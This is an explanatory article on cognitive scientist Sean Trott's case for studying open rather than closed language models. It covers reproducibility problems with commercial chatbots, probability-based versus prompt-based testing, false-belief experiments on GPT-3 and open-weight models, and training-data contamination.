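# Sean Trott's case for using open language models in cognitive science

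## What Trott argues and how he came to it

Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University-Newark who uses large language models to test ideas about human language and the methods of psychology to find out how the models work. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Many researchers have run their experiments on commercial products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In a July 2025 newsletter post, *How I started studying large language models*, Trott reported that over the previous couple of years he had started moving away from closed models such as GPT-4, which researchers can use only through a company's interface that returns text without showing how the model produced it. He is "generally in favor of" using open models for the scientific study of language models. By "open" he means that both the training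 data and the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, are public.

Trott gives two brief reasons for using open models. First, his own work had been moving towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it and requires access to the model's internal states. Second, he thinks other people should be able to reproduce a study's methods and analyses as closely as possible, even if the study looks only at a model's outputs. He finds it understandable that AI companies have focused on useful products rather than reproducible research tools, since they need to make money.

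Trott's preference for open models has exceptions. He still thinks closed models make sense for research on what he calls "LLM-equipped software tools", products in which a language model is one part among several, and on how people interact with them. For example, a study of how people respond to ChatGPT has to use ChatGPT. A project can also use both kinds of model. In April 2025, in his newsletter *The Counterfactual*, Trott used measurements from open models to compare essays by people with essays by ChatGPT.

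Trott's two reasons support slightly less than he concludes from them. Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it or to rerun someone else's experiment on it, but they don't strictly need its training data. Trott asks for the data as well because of what he wants to use the models for.

### What the models are for

Trott calls the field LLM-ology, after "BERT-ology", the half-joking label for research on Google's 2018 model BERT. In *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, Trott (2023) defined it as a research programme on how large language models work "under the hood", including how they compare with people. He divided it into behaviourist and internalist approaches. Behaviourist researchers give a model carefully chosen inputs and analyse its outputs, either the text it predicts or the probabilities it assigns to upcoming tokens, much as a cognitive psychologist tests a person. Internalist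 researchers analyse the states inside the model, an approach closest to neuroscience.

His example of internalist work is a 2019 study by Ian Tenney and others. They trained a simple classifier on the successive layers of BERT and measured how well it could recover different kinds of information at each depth. It could recover part of speech from early layers, but relied more on later ones to work out what a pronoun refers to. Trott sees the two approaches as complementary, with researchers using behavioural tests to chart what a model can do and then analysing its internals to look for the mechanism.

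The internalist half needs the weights. The behaviourist half needs more than a chat window, because Trott's definition includes token probabilities, which a chat window does not supply. In his 2023 essay, Trott took a good deal of openness for granted. He wrote that people call BERT a black box because researchers cannot explain its behaviour, even though they know its exact weights, its training data and roughly how Google optimised it. BERT is an open model, though, and outsiders do not have this information about GPT-4.

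The need for training data comes from another use Trott describes for language models, the "distributional baseline". In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott asks how far linguistic input alone can explain human linguistic behaviour. A model trained only on text has no body, no experience of the physical world and no built-in knowledge of grammar. If it behaves roughly as people do on a task from psychology, then exposure to language is enough, in principle, to produce that behaviour. People may still produce it in a different way, and Trott cautions that showing exposure is sufficient does not show that it is necessary.

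He has applied the idea to two old disputes, over whether children need innate knowledge to learn grammar and whether the ability to reason about other people's beliefs develops partly from hearing language. A model's failure at a task is much less informative than a success. Ong (2024) observed in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that a failure cannot show that the model lacked a necessary ingredient, because a newer model may succeed.

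Using a language model as a baseline for what can be learned from language assumes that the model learned only from the statistics of text. GPT-4 doesn't meet this assumption, because after learning from text it went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers. Trott warns that this supplies extra information and may give such a model an unfair advantage as a baseline. He also estimates that a child is exposed to roughly 10 million words in the first ten years, against billions for GPT-3, so any claim about what a child could learn from language depends on knowing how much text the model was trained on. Another problem is data contamination, an overlap between the training data and the test. Ong raises the possibility that a model which passes a psychological task has simply memorised the answer. Researchers can check for overlap if the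 training data is public, but Ong doubts that this is easy, because the collections are so large that they are hard to assess even when anyone can download them.

The baseline argument is the strongest reason for Trott's stricter sense of "open", although he does not explicitly connect the two in the 2025 post.

### From BERT to Pythia

Trott began graduate school in 2016 with an interest in ambiguity, and he came to language models through the question of how the mind stores word meanings. Psychologists have traditionally treated the mind's vocabulary as a kind of dictionary, with separate entries for the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, had proposed that it is better to think of a word as a cue that moves a system from one state to another. In a network built on this idea, "runs" leads to a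 different internal state after "cheetah" than after "clock", and nothing in the network corresponds to a dictionary entry.

The question was about models' internal states from the start. Word2vec, the popular method of the time, assigned each word a single list of numbers regardless of context, so it could not distinguish the two meanings of "bank". Trott and his labmates examined the hidden states of a recurrent network, then turned to BERT, which was more powerful and easier to use. That work led to papers in 2021 and 2023 on whether BERT's representations could account for human responses to ambiguous words. Anyone could download BERT, so the question of openness hardly arose.

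Trott's case for open models began with his work on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released. In a paper published in 2023, he and colleagues at San Diego tested GPT-3 on a false-belief task, a standard measure of reasoning about other minds, through a programming interface that then still supplied token probabilities. His publication list includes two 2024 papers on whether data generated by language models could supplement or replace data from human participants. He also used GPT-4 in this period. He has not disowned any of this work, and his lab still lists the GPT-3 study among its selected papers. He prefers open models after several years of using closed ones, during which their makers turned them from something close to a research instrument into a consumer product.

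His later experiments use Pythia, a family of open models built for research. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, September 2025) discusses when a mechanism found in one model can be expected in another. The LCC Lab, his group at Rutgers, also lists a 2026 paper by Pamela Rivière and Trott on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on other tokens. It is about how a model settles on the meaning of an ambiguous word, which is roughly the topic Trott started with.

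### Earlier calls for open models

Others had objected to closed models while Trott was still publishing on them. In April 2023, weeks after the release of GPT-4, Anna Rogers and nine co-authors published *Closed AI models make bad baselines*. They were writing for researchers in language technology, where a "baseline" is the system that researchers have to compare new work with. Trott's distributional baseline is something different. Willison (2023) quotes their central claim, that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied", and their proposed rule that nobody should have to compare their work with a system that is not open and reasonably reproducible. The central claim is harsher than anything in Trott's post, which allows for studying closed products as products.

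The same month, Spirling (2023) argued for open models in the *Nature* article *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*. He argued that a second group trying to replicate a study can't know whether the training data will be the same, or whether the company will still support the technology. He wanted governments to help pay for open research models through large collaborations modeled on the particle physics laboratory CERN.

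Ong's 2024 review is the closest to Trott's own field, and it cites Trott's false-belief paper. Ong used the term "GPT-ology" for studies of what a particular commercial model can do, and he asked whether cognitive science should be "yoking the success of our science to such commercial products". He acknowledged that scientists buy commercial software and computing time without much worry, but argued that here the product is the thing under study, and researchers have little influence over it. Ong also linked training data to claims about what is learnable, so that part of Trott's case is not unique to him. Ong expected some problems to remain with open models, because the field would still have to agree on which models to use and how to prompt them.

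### How open is open enough

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment of the question that Trott has co-written. He is the seventh of ten authors, several of them his former labmates, and the paper's claims are the group's. Its definitions are more exact than Trott's own. A closed model accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure that may involve one or more language models and other components, and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its full weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and obtain the whole probability distribution over next tokens.

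Fully open models also come with their training data and training code, and often with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models. Few models are this open, and Willison remarks that OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes its full training data, unlike most open-weight models.

The ten authors mainly distinguish models by whether their weights are available, whereas Trott, writing alone, had called a model open only if its training data was available too. Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data Meta has kept back, are not open by the standard of Trott's post. By the standard of the joint paper, they are good enough for measuring what a model does and comparing it with others, and sometimes for explaining how it works. But the ten authors also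 say that questions about the role of training data often need the data itself, and they advise researchers to choose the most completely documented model they can. For a distributional baseline, the two standards are therefore much the same.

The joint paper is firmer than Trott had been about what researchers should do. It objects to closed models because of their unstable versions, hidden components and withheld information, and advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible. It says reviewers should treat a failure to justify a closed model, or to limit the conclusions accordingly, as valid grounds for rejecting a paper. It also allows wider exceptions than he did. Besides research on products that people use, the authors accept closed models for showing that some system can do a task at all, and for producing solutions that others can check, such as mathematical proofs.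 They knew of only one existing policy on the subject. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. This policy is close to what Rogers and her co-authors had wanted.

### Pythia

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), most of them connected with the research group EleutherAI, designed the Pythia models with this kind of research in mind. They released 16 models, two in each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one cannot come from the text or its order.

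Each model has 154 checkpoints. The team saved one before training began, ten at doubling intervals over the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps through the last, step 143,000. Each step covered about two million tokens, for a total of roughly 300 billion. The team also published a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text used at any step. The original Pile is somewhat larger than 300 billion tokens, so the models trained on it did not go through all of it. Researchers therefore need the tool to establish which text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

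Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance, giving all eight sizes of Pythia the same basic design even where they expected it to hurt the smaller ones. Pythia still did about as well as other public models of its size and time. It was not meant to compete with the best commercial systems, but that may matter less than it seems for Trott's purposes. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the way mainstream models have developed makes them less and less helpful for studying how people predict words.

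The original release included only one training run for each design, which limits generalisation because training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and how the text is shuffled into batches, so a different seed yields a different model. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released the 45 new runs with about 7,000 checkpoints. Larger models would have required too much computing. Most runs of a given size reached similar accuracy, but two of the fifty runs (including the five originals) did not. Both were at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in prediction error during training. A researcher with only one of those two runs could not have told that it was unusual, because there would have been no other run to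 compare it with.

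## Why results from closed models are hard to repeat and to explain

A researcher who downloaded a Pythia checkpoint in 2023 can run the same file today. Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of the 2023 ChatGPT, and the company has changed the product many times since. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Researchers who report a finding about a model assume that the model will stay the same, so that its past answers are a guide to its future ones, but a closed model can change while keeping the same name.

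Researchers using the same closed model may unknowingly test different systems. OpenAI doesn't always update ChatGPT for every user at the same time, and in the past it has not always announced updates. The name "GPT-4o" has covered three dated versions, and the company can change which one users get by default. Some products also draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two researchers who type the same question on the same day may get answers from differently adapted systems. Even a modest update could change a study's results, because merely adding more training text from similar sources can abruptly shift a model's performance.

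Companies also retire models. OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3 models, the family that Trott and his colleagues tested on the false-belief task. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it, which is a little strong, because the published scores still record what GPT-3 did and anyone can give the same test to another model. But nobody can now rerun the original experiment to check those scores.

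### The prime-number study

The best-known evidence of such drift concerns models that are no longer available. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test they asked the models to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime. At first they used 500 numbers, all prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

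Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could get full marks on this test by calling every number prime. They tried the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so the last digit would not give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. The models typically listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

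Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. (Michaelov and colleagues cite the study for a difference of "up to 60%", but the largest change in these figures is 33 percentage points.)

The June score for GPT-4 fits the guessing explanation, since a model that always answered "composite" would get half of this test right. The March score fits less well, because if the March version still labelled 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must also have labelled about 70% of the composites correctly. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Most composite numbers of this size have a factor below 30, and Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded those. The March version may therefore have been able to tell these easier composites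 from primes, and the June version may have lost that ability.

The dispute over GPT-4's mathematical ability hardly matters to anyone trying to repeat a study, because Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that the model's behaviour had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from months of expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust with cheaper further training. They said that these changes in behaviour make it hard to do reproducible research through a company's interface. A psychologist who scores a model's answers is measuring behaviour. Some of the other changes would have affected such a researcher directly, such as GPT-4 becoming less likely to answer opinion surveys. The share of its programs that ran without editing also fell from 52% to 10% in the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, apparently because the June version of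 GPT-4 put formatting marks around the code.

More recent evidence shows that changing models are only part of the problem. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others as a sign that versions of the "same" model still differ widely. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 studies from 2024 conferences that had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five could be rerun, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. The other thirteen could not be rerun because of the state of the shared materials.

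### What produced the answer

Even if a product never changed, a researcher would not know how much of its answer came from the language model. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. The company usually adds a hidden system prompt, its own set of instructions, before the model receives a question. The product may then search the web, look up stored facts, or pass the question to one of several models. It may generate a long chain of reasoning that the user never sees. A filter may then block or alter the answer.

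Any of these steps can change a test score. For example, Schick and others (2023) connected a language model to a calculator, and its arithmetic improved. A psychologist who didn't know about the calculator would have credited the language model itself. Small changes in the wording of a system prompt can also change a model's answers considerably, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few companies to publish any part of its system prompt. When researchers compare two companies' products, differences in the results may therefore come from instructions the researchers mostly can't see.

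Results also depend on the sampling rule, which separate software uses to pick each token from the model's probabilities. The software can take the most probable token every time, but most systems draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Companies generally don't disclose the rule their chat products use. Researchers who connect through a programming interface have often been able to set the temperature, but that control is shrinking. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that specifies a temperature. A researcher using that version cannot repeat an earlier Claude experiment at its original temperature setting, even if the model is still available.

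OpenAI originally offered GPT-3 without these additions, so Trott's early experiments largely avoided the problem. Today's products are closer to what he calls LLM-equipped software tools, a term Michaelov and colleagues borrow from him. If a company kept such a product stable, researchers could measure how well it performs as a whole, but they could not say why it does better or worse than another.

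Will Styler, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, is blunter in *Open 'AI' models are the future*: "if you don't control the model, you're not doing controlled experiments". Taken literally, this would rule out most of psychology, since experimenters don't control their participants' minds. But they do write the instructions and can make sure nobody gave the participants a different set beforehand, which researchers can't do with a closed model.

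### The same test in March and June

Suppose a psychologist gives a commercial chatbot 100 questions about ambiguous sentences, and it gets 78 right in March and 61 right in June. If she runs the test several times each month and the scores stay near 78 in March and near 61 in June, random sampling is an unlikely explanation. She can't tell most of the remaining explanations apart, because in each case she sees only that the answers changed. The table shows which explanations she could exclude if she had saved an open-weight model in March and run it on her own computer both times.

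| Possible reason for the lower score | Could it affect the saved open-weight model? |
|---|---|
| The company retrained or replaced the model | No, the weights are the same file |
| The company rewrote the hidden system prompt | No, she supplies the whole input |
| The product passed the questions to a different model | No, she runs only one model |
| The product began searching the web | No, the model has no web access unless she provides it |
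| The product drew on her conversations from March | No, each run starts afresh |
| A new filter altered some answers | No, unless she installs one |
| The company changed the sampling rule | No, if she sets the rule herself and keeps it the same |
| The hardware, software or numerical precision changed | Yes, but she can record the setup and try to restore it |
| She entered or scored the answers differently | Yes |

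A researcher could make her results easier to repeat by using a dated version of a closed model through a programming interface. The weights should stay fixed, and she could avoid the chat product's memory of past conversations, but she would have to trust the company about what was running.

She could also test an open model alongside the product. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this, as well as reporting the exact version and settings. If the open model's score held steady while the product's fell, she could be fairly confident that her questions and scoring had not caused the drop, but she still would not know what had changed inside the product. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want researchers to prioritise open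 models and standardise how they report their methods.

### How long a version lasts

Michaelov and colleagues write that, to ease the versioning problem, a company would have to let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and give users reason to trust that it was doing both. They knew of no company that did all three. As of late 2026, the large companies do some of this, at least for users of their programming interfaces.

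OpenAI gives many of its models dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. It will shut that version down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The company says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4o only three months ahead. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through the sales team.

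Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. For its newest models, it also names a date, about a year after release, before which it will not retire them. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, on 30 November 2026. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". Google Cloud also publishes retirement dates, after which it permanently deactivates the models.

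Anthropic has gone further on preservation, promising in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring an old model back, but the commitment gives researchers no access in the meantime. So far the company has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still reach that model on Anthropic's website, and others can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running.

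Researchers can lose access to a closed model before its official end date. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. For models launched there before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a final "legacy" period in which new customers cannot use a model and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. So the team that ran a study may still have the model when a team that wants to check the study cannot get it. For later launches, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model.

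The claim that no company guarantees lasting access still holds, although researchers can now choose a version and plan around its retirement. Fourteen or sixteen months may be enough to run a study, but another team may not try to repeat it until after publication, when the model could be gone. These dates also don't help outsiders verify that a dated name has always referred to exactly the same system.

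### What saved weights leave unsolved

A saved model can still give different answers on different machines. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips and software round them differently. People also often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The effects are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report their hardware and software and to publish their code. Closed models have the same weakness, but their makers rarely disclose the details needed to trace it.

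Developers can also update an open-weight model or withdraw it. Publishing the weights lets researchers keep a stable version, but someone has to save it. The authors recommend noting where and when one downloaded the model, storing a copy, and sharing it if the licence allows. Researchers without powerful computers can pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them. Hosts drop models too, so Michaelov and colleagues are too generous when they say that hosting also solves the versioning problem. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists two open-weight models from OpenAI for removal on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A Snowflake customer could still use the two OpenAI models through another host, though, or run them from a saved copy.

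### When a closed model is good enough

One successful run of a closed model can show that some system is able to do a task, even if the company later withdraws the model. Researchers can also treat its score as a rough upper bound for open models, much as machine translation researchers have compared their systems with Google Translate. But the test has to measure what it appears to measure. GPT-4 scored 97.6% on a test that contained only prime numbers, which seemed to show that it could identify primes. Narayanan and Kapoor undermined that conclusion by testing it on numbers that were not prime.

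Such a result also reflects the whole product, so a success by a chatbot with web search is little help in establishing Trott's distributional baseline. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025), on the use of language models in political and social science, argues more broadly that merely showing that a model can or cannot do something, without considering why and under what conditions, is not scientific knowledge. That seems too strict, because a single success can refute a theory that implies the task is impossible.

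Some answers can also be checked without the model that produced them. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check each step, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model ever produces it again. But a chatbot's score on a psychological test is a claim about the chatbot itself, so checking it means running the test again.

Closed models are often the right choice for research on how people use AI products or are affected by them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots that have hidden instructions and filters in place, so a study of the language model alone could miss what they experience. Two of Trott's co-authors on the joint paper, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, have tested whether people can tell such systems from a human. Closed models also suit research on harm, where even one documented case can matter immediately if the product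 is widely used. Michaelov and colleagues accept, though, that findings of this kind may not generalise far. A study of people using ChatGPT in March describes the product OpenAI was running that month, so the methods section should give the date.

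## What a text-only interface hides

Even if a chatbot never changed and had no hidden instructions, researchers would see only the words it wrote. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. Researchers can't see how probable the alternatives were, and usually can't see the text the model learned from either.

### Comparing two words

The joint paper illustrates the first gap with a camper who has forgotten her pillow. As a substitute, "she filled up an old sweater with" something. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. To find out whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. The usual measure is the log odds:

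log odds = log p(leaves) − log p(water)

A positive value means that the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". In an invented example, one model gives "clothes" a probability of 40%, "leaves" 2% and "water" 0.1%. "Leaves" is 20 times as probable as "water", so the log odds (using natural logarithms) are about 3.0. A second model also gives "clothes" 40%, but "leaves" 0.1% and "water" 0.2%, so its log odds are about −0.7. If both models always output their most probable word, a researcher reading the text will see "clothes" from each and no difference between them.

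The researcher could estimate the probabilities by random sampling, but this would take thousands of attempts. In 100 attempts, the first model would write "leaves" about twice and probably never write "water". The estimates would also be wrong if the company's sampling settings or filters distorted the model's probabilities.

The log odds for a single sentence can still be misleading, because "water" is a more common word than "leaves" and may get a higher probability for that reason alone. A better experiment compares the same two words in two contexts that call for different answers, and measures how much the log odds change.

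Some companies report word probabilities through their programming interfaces, but usually only for the words the model produced or a few of the likeliest alternatives. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that lets researchers choose which words to get probabilities for. Asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't solve this problem, since the number it writes need not match the probability it computed. Michaelov and colleagues give medical diagnosis as a case where such a mismatch would matter.

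### Asking the model which is right

A researcher with only a chat window could ask the model whether leaves or water would make the better pillow. But this is a different test, because the model has to interpret a question, compare two options and report a choice. A small model might fail at this even if it can predict sensible words in ordinary text.

Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One experiment used 395 pairs of sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and the same sentence ending in "interview". They compared the probabilities each model gave the two endings, and separately asked the model which ending was more likely to come next. They ran similar tests on predicting the last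 word of a sentence and on grammar.

Comparing probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a rule of language even if it fails when asked about it. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for them. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting researchers look up the probabilities of tokens they chose in one of its remaining older-style models.

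Later tests support the claim that asking a model gives different results from comparing its probabilities, but not the claim that probabilities always do better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On grammar, models below 70 billion parameters scored higher when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones scored higher when asked directly. Both methods were highly accurate, yet they agreed only weakly on individual items (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed. So a model's answer to a question about language is poor evidence of its internal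 probabilities.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much larger advantage for asking. He tested 17 models on which word an answer should stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, it should be "senator" and not "book". Every model did better than chance when he compared probabilities. When he asked them to choose, the small models did worse, but some of the larger ones did much better, and the best reached 95.3%.

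Pasternak thinks this happens because models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, so the probabilities of such sentences are a noisy measure. When he marked emphasis with random strings of symbols, which are even more unusual, accuracy generally fell more for probabilities than for forced choices. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the inference from "some" to "not all". Comparing probabilities usually gave lower accuracy there too than asking the models, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

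Michaelov and colleagues call comparing probabilities the most reliable way to test whether a model can produce grammatical text. This claim is well supported for small models but too strong as a general rule. Their warning that asking questions favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which could make closed models look better than open ones, is better supported. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities, roughly production and comprehension, and that researchers need both. They can use both only on a model whose probabilities they can see. Even when Hu and Levy, Song and colleagues, and Pasternak asked questions, they scored the answers by the probabilities of replies such as "A" and "B", which a chat window would not have shown them.

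### GPT-3 and false beliefs

Trott's GPT-3 study depended on being able to choose which words to measure. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues tested whether a system could learn from language alone to track what other people believe. They used the false-belief task, in which someone moves an object and the participant must say where another person thinks it is.

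In one story, Sean puts a book in a box. Anna then moves it to a basket, either while Sean is watching or while he is out of the room. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader has to supply the next word. The right answer is "basket" if Sean saw the move and "box" if he didn't.

The researchers wrote 12 new stories so that GPT-3 could not have been trained on them. They made 16 versions of each, for a total of 192 passages. Every passage mentioned each location twice. The versions also varied which location came first and which came last, so a model could not do well by repeating the most recent one. For each passage, the researchers calculated the log odds by subtracting the log probability of the final location from that of the starting location. A model that tracks Sean's beliefs should have higher log odds when he missed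 the move than when he saw it.

GPT-3's log odds shifted in the right direction. The model gave the correct location the higher probability on 74.5% of passages. The human participants, who each read one passage and filled in the missing word, were right 82.7% of the time.

That human figure depends on which participants are counted. The team recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613. Most of the others, 513 people, were dropped for failing at least one of two questions about where the object really was. When the researchers ignored those checks and dropped only answers that named neither location, human accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. They had registered the stricter rule in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. The stricter rule probably gives a better estimate of how attentive readers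 perform, but the gap between people and GPT-3 is less certain than it looks from the two headline numbers.

The probabilities also let the researchers test whether the statistics of language fully explained the human answers. If so, knowing whether Sean saw the move should not have helped predict people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's log odds. It still helped considerably. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language can explain some sensitivity to other people's beliefs, but that humans also draw on something else, such as an inborn capacity or experience beyond language. They did not decide whether GPT-3 attributes beliefs to people. Its score could mean that it does so to a limited degree, or that the task doesn't require this ability.

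The researchers also tested GPT-3 on text alone, taking its single most probable next word as its answer. It scored 73.4%, almost the same as before. A text-only interface would therefore have been enough to measure accuracy, but it would not have supplied the graded measure they used to predict human responses.

This GPT-3 is also hard to treat as a baseline for language exposure because the version they used, text-davinci-002, had received extra training on following instructions. The largest version without that training scored only 60.4% on the most-probable-word test, so some of the success may have come from the extra training. Outsiders cannot inspect the examples OpenAI used for that training.

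OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. The replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was due to shut down on 28 September 2026.

### The same test on 41 open-weight models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and three colleagues repeated the study on 41 open-weight models, which other researchers can download. The models came from five families, including Pythia and OLMo 2. The team gave them the same 192 passages and compared the results with the original human data. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 14 of the models were sensitive to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3.

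No model fully accounted for the human answers, so the main conclusion of the GPT-3 study held up. Larger models were generally more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The researchers also gave the 21 models with instruction training the task as a question instead of a sentence to complete. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

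Having many models also let the team separate two effects that a single score would have mixed. People were more likely to choose the object's old location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after a sentence about where he went to look, perhaps because "thinks" often introduces a false belief. The models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of their range. But whether the character had seen the object being moved affected people much more than it affected any of the models. Trott and colleagues inferred that language statistics could explain the first effect but not, on this evidence, the second.

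The models in this sample are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the authors accept that the best closed models might score higher. But a higher score from a closed model would be weak evidence about what language exposure alone can teach. A larger, well-documented open model that matched people would challenge the authors' conclusion more seriously.

### When the test is in the training data

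Ong's worry that a model may have memorised the answer is especially serious for classic psychology tasks. Textbooks, papers and websites have reprinted the false-belief stories for decades, often with the answer and an explanation. A model trained to predict this text learns that these stories continue with the character looking in the wrong place. It can then give the right answer without working out what the character saw.

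One way to check is to change the story so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In a well-known version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original and failed the altered version, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). This suggests that GPT-3.5 was relying on the usual pattern of the story, but a model could also fail for other reasons, such as missing the importance of the word "transparent". Researchers would need to search the training data to find out whether it included the original story.

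If the data is public, the simplest check is to search it for long strings of words that also appear in the test. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. If someone rewrites Sean's story so that Maria leaves her keys in a drawer and Tom moves them to a shelf, the two stories may not share any long strings, even though the task and the reasoning needed to solve it are the same.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much ordinary searches miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a more recent model in the OLMo family, including all the data from the later stages and a random 1% of the much larger collection used in the first stage. A program turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages with similar content had similar lists. Another language model then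 judged whether the passages closest to each test question posed the same problem or supplied the key to solving it.

They found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. They also found that at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, appeared word for word in one of the Olmo 3 training sets, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

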